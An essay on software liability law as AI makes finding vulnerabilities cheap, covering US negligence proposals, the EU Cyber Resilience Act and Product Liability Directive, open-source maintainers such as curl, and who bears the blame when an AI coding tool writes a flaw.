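Memory errors are the best test of whether finding bugs is enough, because AI is good at detecting them and programmers know how to prevent them. In languages such as C and C++, a programming mistake can let a program read or write memory it should not access. Memory-safe languages such as Rust block most of these mistakes automatically. A vendor can keep writing C++ and pay for repeated AI audits, or write new code in Rust and avoid most of these errors.

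CISA and the FBI favored prevention in *Product Security Bad Practices*, voluntary guidance completed in January 2025. They called it dangerous to develop new products for critical infrastructure in a memory-unsafe language when good alternatives are readily available. For existing products, they asked vendors only to publish a plan for dealing with memory errors by the start of 2026.

Google's experience with Android supports that distinction. Google wrote more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, according to Google's November 2025 figures. Google also estimated that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code. Rust changes spent less time in review and developers undid them less often, so safer code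 did not slow Google down. Android is one project with an unusually capable owner, but this is good evidence that prevention can be practical for new code.

A complete rewrite of old code is often impractical and could introduce new bugs, so a careful vendor might audit the code with AI and rewrite only its most exposed parts. If AI makes translation into safer languages cheap and reliable, courts could reasonably expect vendors to rewrite more of it.

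Each bug an audit finds forces someone to decide, often under deadline pressure, whether to fix it before release. Preventing the whole class of bugs also removes those decisions. Sistany makes this argument for formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification. A court that asked only whether the vendor had run an AI audit might therefore excuse a vendor that had neglected a better precaution.

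### Dempsey's floor and safe harbor

Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* combines three rules to make a vendor's obligations more predictable. A vendor would be almost automatically liable for harm caused by flaws that fall below a minimum standard, or floor. Pell and Dempsey (2024) discussed default passwords, path traversal and buffer overflows (a type of memory error) as examples in an interview, *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*. For other flaws, a court would ask whether the vendor had rejected a reasonable alternative design that would not have cost much more. A vendor that followed good development practices would have a safe harbor from liability for unexpected, hard-to-detect flaws.

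Dempsey did not want good process to excuse every flaw. Existing frameworks let developers identify their own risks and choose how to address them, so a developer that underestimates its risks can comply and still ship a dangerous product. He also did not want courts to work out the whole standard case by case. That process took decades for cars, and juries usually do not explain what the manufacturer should have done differently.

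Cheap discovery has little effect on the clearest parts of the floor, because a vendor never needed AI to know that it had shipped a default password. It has a larger effect on the safe harbor, because many flaws that were once hard to detect no longer are. A safe harbor based on a 2024 list of good practices could protect a vendor that never used the tools available in 2026. Whoever maintained the list would have to update it and decide when a tool was good and cheap enough to require.

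Graham's and Williams's objections apply mainly to the floor. Nearly automatic liability is easiest to defend for a class of bugs that a standard technique prevents almost everywhere, such as SQL injection. Path traversal fits better under the test of reasonable alternatives, because an obvious mistake may deserve a different answer from a very obscure one. Schneier supports Dempsey's approach and thinks courts can handle the cases in between, as they do when they divide blame for car accidents and food poisoning.

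### The CrowdStrike outage

Musser objects that most liability proposals would not cover the CrowdStrike outage, and this applies to Dempsey's too. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update used 21 inputs, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read memory outside the intended area, which is a well-known class of bug, and crashed the computer.

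CrowdStrike could have limited the damage without finding the bug in advance. Musser cites an article by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, who argued that CrowdStrike should have sent the update to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. This precaution was cheap and did not involve AI. A legal standard focused on vulnerability audits would not have covered it.

Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights after the outage and sued CrowdStrike for losses it put at $500 million. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have caught the error if it had tested the update on even one computer. In May 2025, a Georgia state judge allowed Delta to pursue claims including gross negligence, a more serious failure than ordinary carelessness. The ruling did not establish that CrowdStrike was liable, but it showed that a large customer can sometimes get past a vendor's early legal defenses if the alleged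 failure is basic enough, even when no hacker was involved.

Musser also worries that vendors liable only for vulnerabilities would neglect other risks. A vendor might rush out a patch for a low-risk vulnerability, even if the patch could crash its customers' computers, because it could be sued over the vulnerability but not over the crash. AI worsens this problem by finding so many vulnerabilities to patch. A duty to take reasonable care over the whole product would encourage vendors to weigh the risk of the patch as well.

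### Why liability might discourage looking

An AI audit also creates evidence. Suppose a model reports a serious flaw, an engineer confirms it, and a manager postpones the repair until after the release. If an attacker then exploits the flaw, the injured customer's lawyers can demand the audit records before trial, and the vendor can no longer say that it did not know. Sistany, discussing European product liability law, calls such a record "unusually good evidence of both defect and foreseeability".

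A vendor could reduce this risk by searching less for bugs. Sistany calls a duty triggered by knowledge a "tax on looking" and traces the warning to Rescorla. The incentive not to look is strongest if vendors are liable only for vulnerabilities they knew about, as the Solarium Commission proposed. It is weaker under negligence, which also covers vulnerabilities a reasonable vendor should have known about. But some incentive remains, because a plaintiff can more easily prove what a vendor knew, using its own bug tracker, than what an audit it never ran would have found.

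The law firm Wiley Rein advises that having lawyers direct an AI audit may strengthen a vendor's claim that the results are privileged, meaning that it can withhold them from opponents in court. This could make a nervous vendor more willing to look for flaws, but it could also deny customers the best evidence that the vendor ignored a serious one. However, privilege generally protects communications with lawyers, not the fact that a flaw exists.

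### Making it safer to look

An independent record would remove much of the advantage vendors get from not looking for bugs. Sistany's model is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued to federal civilian agencies on June 10, 2026. It ranks vulnerabilities by how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much damage it could do. Agencies have three days to deal with the most urgent vulnerabilities and can leave the least urgent until the next major upgrade. So the government accepts that leaving a known flaw unfixed for a while can be reasonable.

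A federal agency's repair period can start when CISA adds the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, or when the agency detects the flaw on its own system and records it on a federal dashboard. An earlier directive had already required agencies to report vulnerabilities through that dashboard, mostly automatically, so an agency that stopped looking for them would leave a visible gap in its reports.

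No similar system covers what vendors find in their own products. Sistany suggests that an auditor, a certification body, an escrow arrangement or a government contract could provide one. But an agency scans mostly for published flaws, while a vendor's AI audit searches for new ones. The vendor can choose a weaker model, run it fewer times or leave out the riskiest code. A useful record would need to show how thoroughly the vendor searched as well as what it found. It would also need strong protection, since attackers could use a list of confirmed and unrepaired flaws.

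Another approach is to protect companies that share their findings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits over sharing cyber threat information in the ways it specifies, and exempts that information from public-records requests. The policy consultant Evan Swarztrauber told Tews in *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* (2026) that companies fear a lawsuit if they admit to a security problem. He also summarized the skeptic's reply: "As long as I go to confession, I can keep sinning." But the 2015 law protects only sharing and does not excuse a vendor for having shipped the flaw.

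A temporary extension keeps the law in force until December 11, 2026, and industry groups want Congress to renew it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Tews's interview traces the dispute to Paul's anger over CISA's earlier work on misinformation, so it has little to do with software flaws.

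Independent records encourage repairs more than protection for sharing does, because they let outsiders see what a vendor left unfixed. Protection for sharing is easier to provide, since the law already exists, and other companies can get warnings sooner. But it gives a vendor little reason to fix anything unless the protection depends on a prompt repair.

### What cheap discovery leaves unchanged

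Strong evidence that a vendor was careless does not establish that it must pay damages. Even if the vendor of the clinic's scheduling software could have found its SQL injection flaw for $25, the clinic's claim would still face the economic loss rule and the disclaimers in the software license, neither of which depends on the price of an audit.

The clinic would also have to prove causation. Its records might not show how the attacker got in, or might show that an employee had ignored a patch for months. If the vendor never ran an audit, the clinic would need to prove that a reasonable one would have found this flaw. An expert could run a model available at the time on the old code, perhaps hundreds of times, and report how often it found the flaw. The result would be useful evidence, provided that nobody used hindsight to steer the model.

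Finally, the law may not compensate buyers for the loss. In 2021, researchers discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source component, and one federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. Musser compares that kind of expense to the cost of repairing a product, which buyers normally bear unless a warranty says otherwise. In another case, Intel fixed a vulnerability in some of its processors with a patch that slowed them by as much as half. Customers sued for negligence, but a federal court dismissed their claims in 2024 under the economic loss rule. Showing that Intel could have found the flaw cheaply would not have helped them.

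## Who should carry the duty: vendors, open-source developers or makers of AI coding tools?

Most commercial software contains open-source code that its vendor did not write. Suppose the clinic's scheduling program uses a free library to read scanned insurance cards, and an attacker gets in through a memory error in that library. An AI audit would have found the error. The library's maintainer could have fixed it once for everybody, but earns nothing from the scheduling program and may not know the program exists. The clinic probably could not tell that the program used the library. The vendor chose the library, knows how the program uses it and charges for the result. Because the library's code is public, the vendor could also have audited and repaired it without anyone's permission.

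Those facts support putting the duty on the vendor, as the Biden administration proposed. The European Union has passed two laws that do this, one that sets requirements for vendors and another that gives some of the people they harm the right to sue.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most connected hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU. From December 11, 2027, these products must be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" when they go on sale. Vendors must also test their products regularly, list the main components, and fix vulnerabilities without delay, taking the risk into account. These duties last at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Fines run up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

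The Act requires a vendor to take care when it builds someone else's component, such as the flawed library, into a product, even if the component is free. Depending on the risk, that can mean checking whether the component gets regular updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases or running extra security tests. A vendor that finds a vulnerability in the library must tell the maintainer, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written.

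Reporting duties began earlier, on September 11, 2026. A vendor that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72. It must file a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

The reporting rules apply to products already on the market, but the main duties apply to those products only if the vendor substantially modifies them after December 2027. A security patch normally doesn't count. The Act therefore does little about the old code that is most expensive to repair. It covers cloud services only where they support a product, such as the server behind a mobile app. If the clinic used its scheduling software entirely through a website, the Act would probably not apply.

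### Does the law care what a vendor knows?

Sistany argues that every rule reaching vendors takes effect only when someone else exploits a flaw, not when the vendor knows about it internally. This is correct for the reporting duties. If an AI audit finds a serious flaw and the vendor postpones the repair, the vendor doesn't have to report the flaw until an attacker exploits it.

But the claim is too broad for the duties that begin in 2027. If the vendor has confirmed that attackers could exploit the flaw and ships the product anyway, it has sold a product with a known exploitable vulnerability, whether or not anyone attacks. Sistany concedes that the Cyber Resilience Act's vulnerability-handling rules will apply without an incident, but says they require a process, not the repair of any particular flaw before any particular release. The Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities does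 require such flaws to be repaired before release. A separate provision requires a vendor that knows, or has reason to believe, that a product breaks the rules to correct, withdraw or recall it.

Vendors will still be able to dispute whether a vulnerability was "known" or "exploitable". The Act doesn't specify who must know about a vulnerability for it to count as "known". A vendor might argue that the word means publicly known, although the Act also requires vendors to document the vulnerabilities they become aware of, which suggests that their own knowledge counts. "Exploitable" means that an attacker could use the flaw effectively under practical conditions, and engineers can disagree about that.

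Sistany's argument about enforcement is stronger. A regulator cannot see a vendor's bug tracker, so it often won't learn what the vendor knew. It can demand the vendor's documentation, but only if it has a reason to. A vendor might also prefer to know less about its product's flaws. The Act discourages this by requiring "effective and regular tests", and a vendor that refused to use cheap, widely available AI tools would have trouble arguing that its tests were effective.

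### Strict liability for a narrow set of losses

The Cyber Resilience Act's fines do not compensate anyone. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products first sold from that day. Directives bind governments, so if a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot use this one to sue a private company.

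The Directive treats software as a product and imposes strict liability, so a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Under its recitals, which explain how to read its articles, this applies to software used as an online service, and a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. A vendor cannot use its license to avoid liability. It remains fully liable even if a criminal exploited the flaw, but its liability can be reduced if the injured person carelessly failed to install an update.

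Once a claim is plausible, a court can also order the vendor to disclose the evidence it has. If the vendor refuses, or if its product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the vendor can try to rebut this. From December 2027, proof that a vendor knowingly shipped an exploitable flaw could therefore lead to a fine and also help a victim win compensation.

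Only natural persons can claim, so the clinic would still recover nothing under rules that otherwise seem close to what US advocates want. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work. If ransomware came in through a flaw in a home backup program and destroyed a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them. If the family could retrieve copies from elsewhere for free, it might have no loss to claim.

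The clinic's patients would be little better off. The recitals distinguish destroyed data from leaked data, and they rule out claims based on privacy violations or purely financial losses on their own. Patients might have a claim under data protection law, which the Directive does not change. Europe has stopped licenses from blocking these claims, but has kept a limit much like the US economic loss rule.

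### Could anyone have found the flaw?

The development risk defense protects a vendor that can prove the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. AI auditing should narrow this defense considerably, because the recitals base the test on the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the particular vendor knew. If a commercially available model could have found the flaw, a vendor that never ran it has a poor defense.

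The Directive's standard is stricter than negligence. A vendor that ran a thorough AI audit and missed the flaw may well have taken reasonable care. To avoid liability under the Directive, it would have to prove that the flaw was undiscoverable, and its failed search would be evidence of that but not proof. The claimant could rebut that evidence by finding the flaw with a different model, or with more runs of the same one.

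It is harder to decide what counts as "accessible" when AI models are restricted. The EU's Court of Justice adopted the accessibility condition in a 1997 case, *Commission v United Kingdom*. The court's adviser contrasted research in an international English-language journal with research in a local Chinese journal that never circulated outside Manchuria, and thought it unfair to expect a European manufacturer to know about the Chinese research. In April 2026, when only about 50 organizations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a small vendor could have argued that the model was similarly out of reach. That argument gets weaker each time a comparable model goes on sale.

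The defense also depends on timing. It refers to knowledge when the product went on sale "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", and a vendor keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If a program was first sold in 2026 and still receives updates in 2029, a claimant would say it should be judged by the tools available in 2029. The vendor would reply that, because of the word "or", the tools of 2026 are enough. The recitals do not settle the question. One mentions only the period of control, which favors the claimant, but another joins both times with the same "or".

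Even before AI, the defense may not have protected vendors from many ordinary bugs. Mozilla thought that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw that Mythos Preview identified in Firefox, so those flaws were arguably always discoverable. AI makes that much easier to demonstrate in court. The defense could still apply to a flaw exposed by an entirely new kind of attack. Vendors may do better by arguing that there was no defect, since people are not entitled to expect perfect software. Under the Directive, a later update does not by itself make the earlier version defective. The Directive also lets countries abolish the defense for particular kinds of products if they can justify doing so.

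### How open-source developers won their exemption

The first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission published in September 2022, exempted open-source software outside commercial activity, but it seemed to define commercial activity broadly. Charging for technical support could count, and many projects survive on support contracts. The Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Python programming language, warned in April 2023 that it could become financially responsible for any product containing Python code, although it had earned nothing from those products. That month, a group including the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe and the Open Source Initiative complained in an open letter that the Commission had not properly consulted them and that the law would discourage open-source development.

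They won most of what they wanted. The final Cyber Resilience Act treats open-source software as commercial only if its maker monetizes it. Money from companies that use the software does not alone make it commercial, and neither do donations without a profit motive or support fees that only cover costs. People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties under the Act.

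The Act created a new legal category with lighter duties, "stewards", for organizations such as foundations that provide sustained support for open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with regulators and, where they are involved in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Act exempts them from fines.

The Product Liability Directive has a similar exemption. If a vendor builds a free, noncommercial library into its product and the library causes harm, the victim can sue the vendor but not the volunteers who wrote the library. The exemption depends on how people supply the code, not on how important it is, so the maintainer of a library inside a billion devices can have no legal duty to fix it. That is defensible only if the vendors that profit from the library fix it.

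### What happened to curl

The curl project shows how much of that work now falls on maintainers. Programs use curl to transfer data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. No company owns the project. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time and estimated in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations (Stenberg, 2026).

In 2019 curl began paying outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities. By 2025 people were using AI to send it many worthless reports in the hope of a reward. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty*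 (Stenberg, 2026) calls this an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting".

Then the reports got better. By April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports were no longer a problem, even though almost every report now involved AI. The share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% or 16%, according to a summary of Stenberg's post. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, all widely used open-source projects, noticed the same change. Removing the reward may have helped curl, but it therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Stenberg mainly credited better tools.

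Better reports brought more work. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. At a confirmation rate of 15%, people must investigate six or seven reports to find one vulnerability, and the good reports are long and detailed. Stenberg said that for each real flaw he assesses its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code and drafts a public advisory. He was spending almost all his days on this work, and his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time.

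Curl's maintainers still had to check findings that AI vendors' tools had already labelled. When someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes another scan with 45 findings, of which the team judged five to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Fixing ordinary bugs is useful but not an emergency, and earlier AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl.

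Some of the flaws were serious. Stenberg said in May that curl had published no high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. In October 2026 the project brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix one, along with 21 lesser vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Stenberg (2026) thought that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed by one point in 2026.

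### Should commercial users pay for the repairs?

A legal duty on Stenberg would not have given him more time, and might have persuaded him to stop working on curl. Vendors that build curl into their products could hire people to do the work. Stenberg asked them to, preferably by buying support contracts, and some already do. But he expected no significant change, and joked that curl might be better off if it had once shipped a disastrous bug, because other projects had attracted funding that way. A vendor has little reason to pay for a repair that its competitors will get for free. A duty on every commercial user would reduce that free-riding.

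A badly designed duty could also make the maintainers' problem worse. If a thousand vendors audit the same library with similar models, many will find the same flaws, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires each of them to tell the maintainer. Vendors have to share a fix only if they have written one, so they can wait for the maintainer's patch, although they remain responsible for fixing their own products. Vendors that write private patches may have slightly different versions of the library, which makes later updates harder.

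Vendors could save money by jointly paying for one audit of a shared library and for staff to confirm the findings and submit tested patches. The Cyber Resilience Act partly provides for this. It lets the Commission create voluntary security attestations for open-source software, which companies using the software could finance, but it doesn't require anyone to pay. Regulators could encourage payment by counting a contribution to a good shared audit as part of a vendor's due diligence, while still holding the vendor responsible for the product it sells. This arrangement would help small vendors most, because they may be unable to repair unfamiliar code on their own.

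### When an AI wrote the flaw

Now suppose the clinic's vendor used an AI coding tool that wrote the SQL injection flaw. A developer accepted the code after a quick look, and the vendor shipped it. The clinic could try to blame the vendor, the developer or the tool's maker.

The risk is realistic. In 2025 the code-testing company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks that they could complete securely or insecurely, and 45% of the results contained a known type of flaw. The models avoided SQL injection about four times out of five but did far worse at preventing cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other people view. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws, chose tasks that invited them, and did not test human programmers for comparison. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, so 45% is a poor estimate of today's rate,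 but the test is still good evidence that working code can be insecure.

The claim against the vendor is the simplest. The vendor chose to use the AI coding tool, controlled testing and sold the product, and the same kind of AI that wrote the code could have checked it cheaply. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes this approach, treating whoever markets a product under its own name as the manufacturer, even if someone else developed it. There is no reason in US law to excuse a vendor because a machine wrote the code, but the economic loss rule and the software license would still protect the vendor as they usually do.

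Suing an employed programmer would achieve little, because an employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work and few programmers could pay for the damage from a data breach. The employer also probably made the important decisions, such as how much generated code one person had to review in a day. A freelancer who sells finished software is a vendor and should have a vendor's duties.

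The toolmaker is a more serious candidate because it can prevent flaws for all its customers at once, for example by training its model always to keep user input separate from database commands. But it usually doesn't know where the code will run or what other safeguards will be in place, and it can point out that the vendor had a chance to review the code. Its contract will probably help protect it from liability too. In its consumer terms in 2025, OpenAI told users to check the output, offered the service "as is", and capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater. Some toolmakers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over generated code, but that promise does not cover security flaws.

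The toolmaker's liability under European law is uncertain. The Directive's recitals treat a provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, so the provider of a defective coding tool can be strictly liable. But they also classify "the mere source code of software" as information, not a product. A toolmaker could argue that it supplied only source code, which became a product when the vendor shipped it. A victim could answer that the defective product was the tool, or that the generated code was a component of the finished program. The Directive has not yet taken effect, so no court has had to decide between these arguments.

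Making the vendor liable to victims first is the more workable rule, because victims can identify the vendor but usually can't tell which tool wrote a particular line. The vendor could then negotiate with the toolmaker over who bears the cost, although a small vendor has little power to change the toolmaker's standard terms. The case for suing the toolmaker directly is stronger if it advertised the code as secure, or if its agent wrote and released the software without human review, since the toolmaker then can't rely on someone else having checked the code.

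### Britain's voluntary code

The UK's Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, is voluntary, and breaking it carries no penalty of its own. It sets out 14 principles for companies that sell software to other organizations, covering secure design, protection of the systems that build the software, updates, and communication with customers. Under the code, vendors should know which outside components they use, test before release, look for vulnerabilities in those components and fix them promptly. They should also give customers at least a year's notice before ending support.

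The government could introduce a voluntary code without waiting for Parliament and revise it as AI tools improve, and small vendors could adopt it gradually. Buyers could also make its principles enforceable against a vendor by writing them into the contract. But buyers would need the knowledge and bargaining power to insist on this, and Ross Anderson argued that software buyers usually lack the knowledge.

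In November 2025 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee went further than the code, calling for software companies to be liable for insecure products. The government instead recruited "ambassadors" to promote the code, and in January 2026 it named companies including Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Sage and Santander. Their support shows that some large firms find the code acceptable, but not how many vendors follow it or whether those that do release software with fewer flaws.

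Britain also has some binding rules. Since April 2024 it has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. British vendors that sell covered products in the EU will have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements from December 2027, whether or not they follow the British code.
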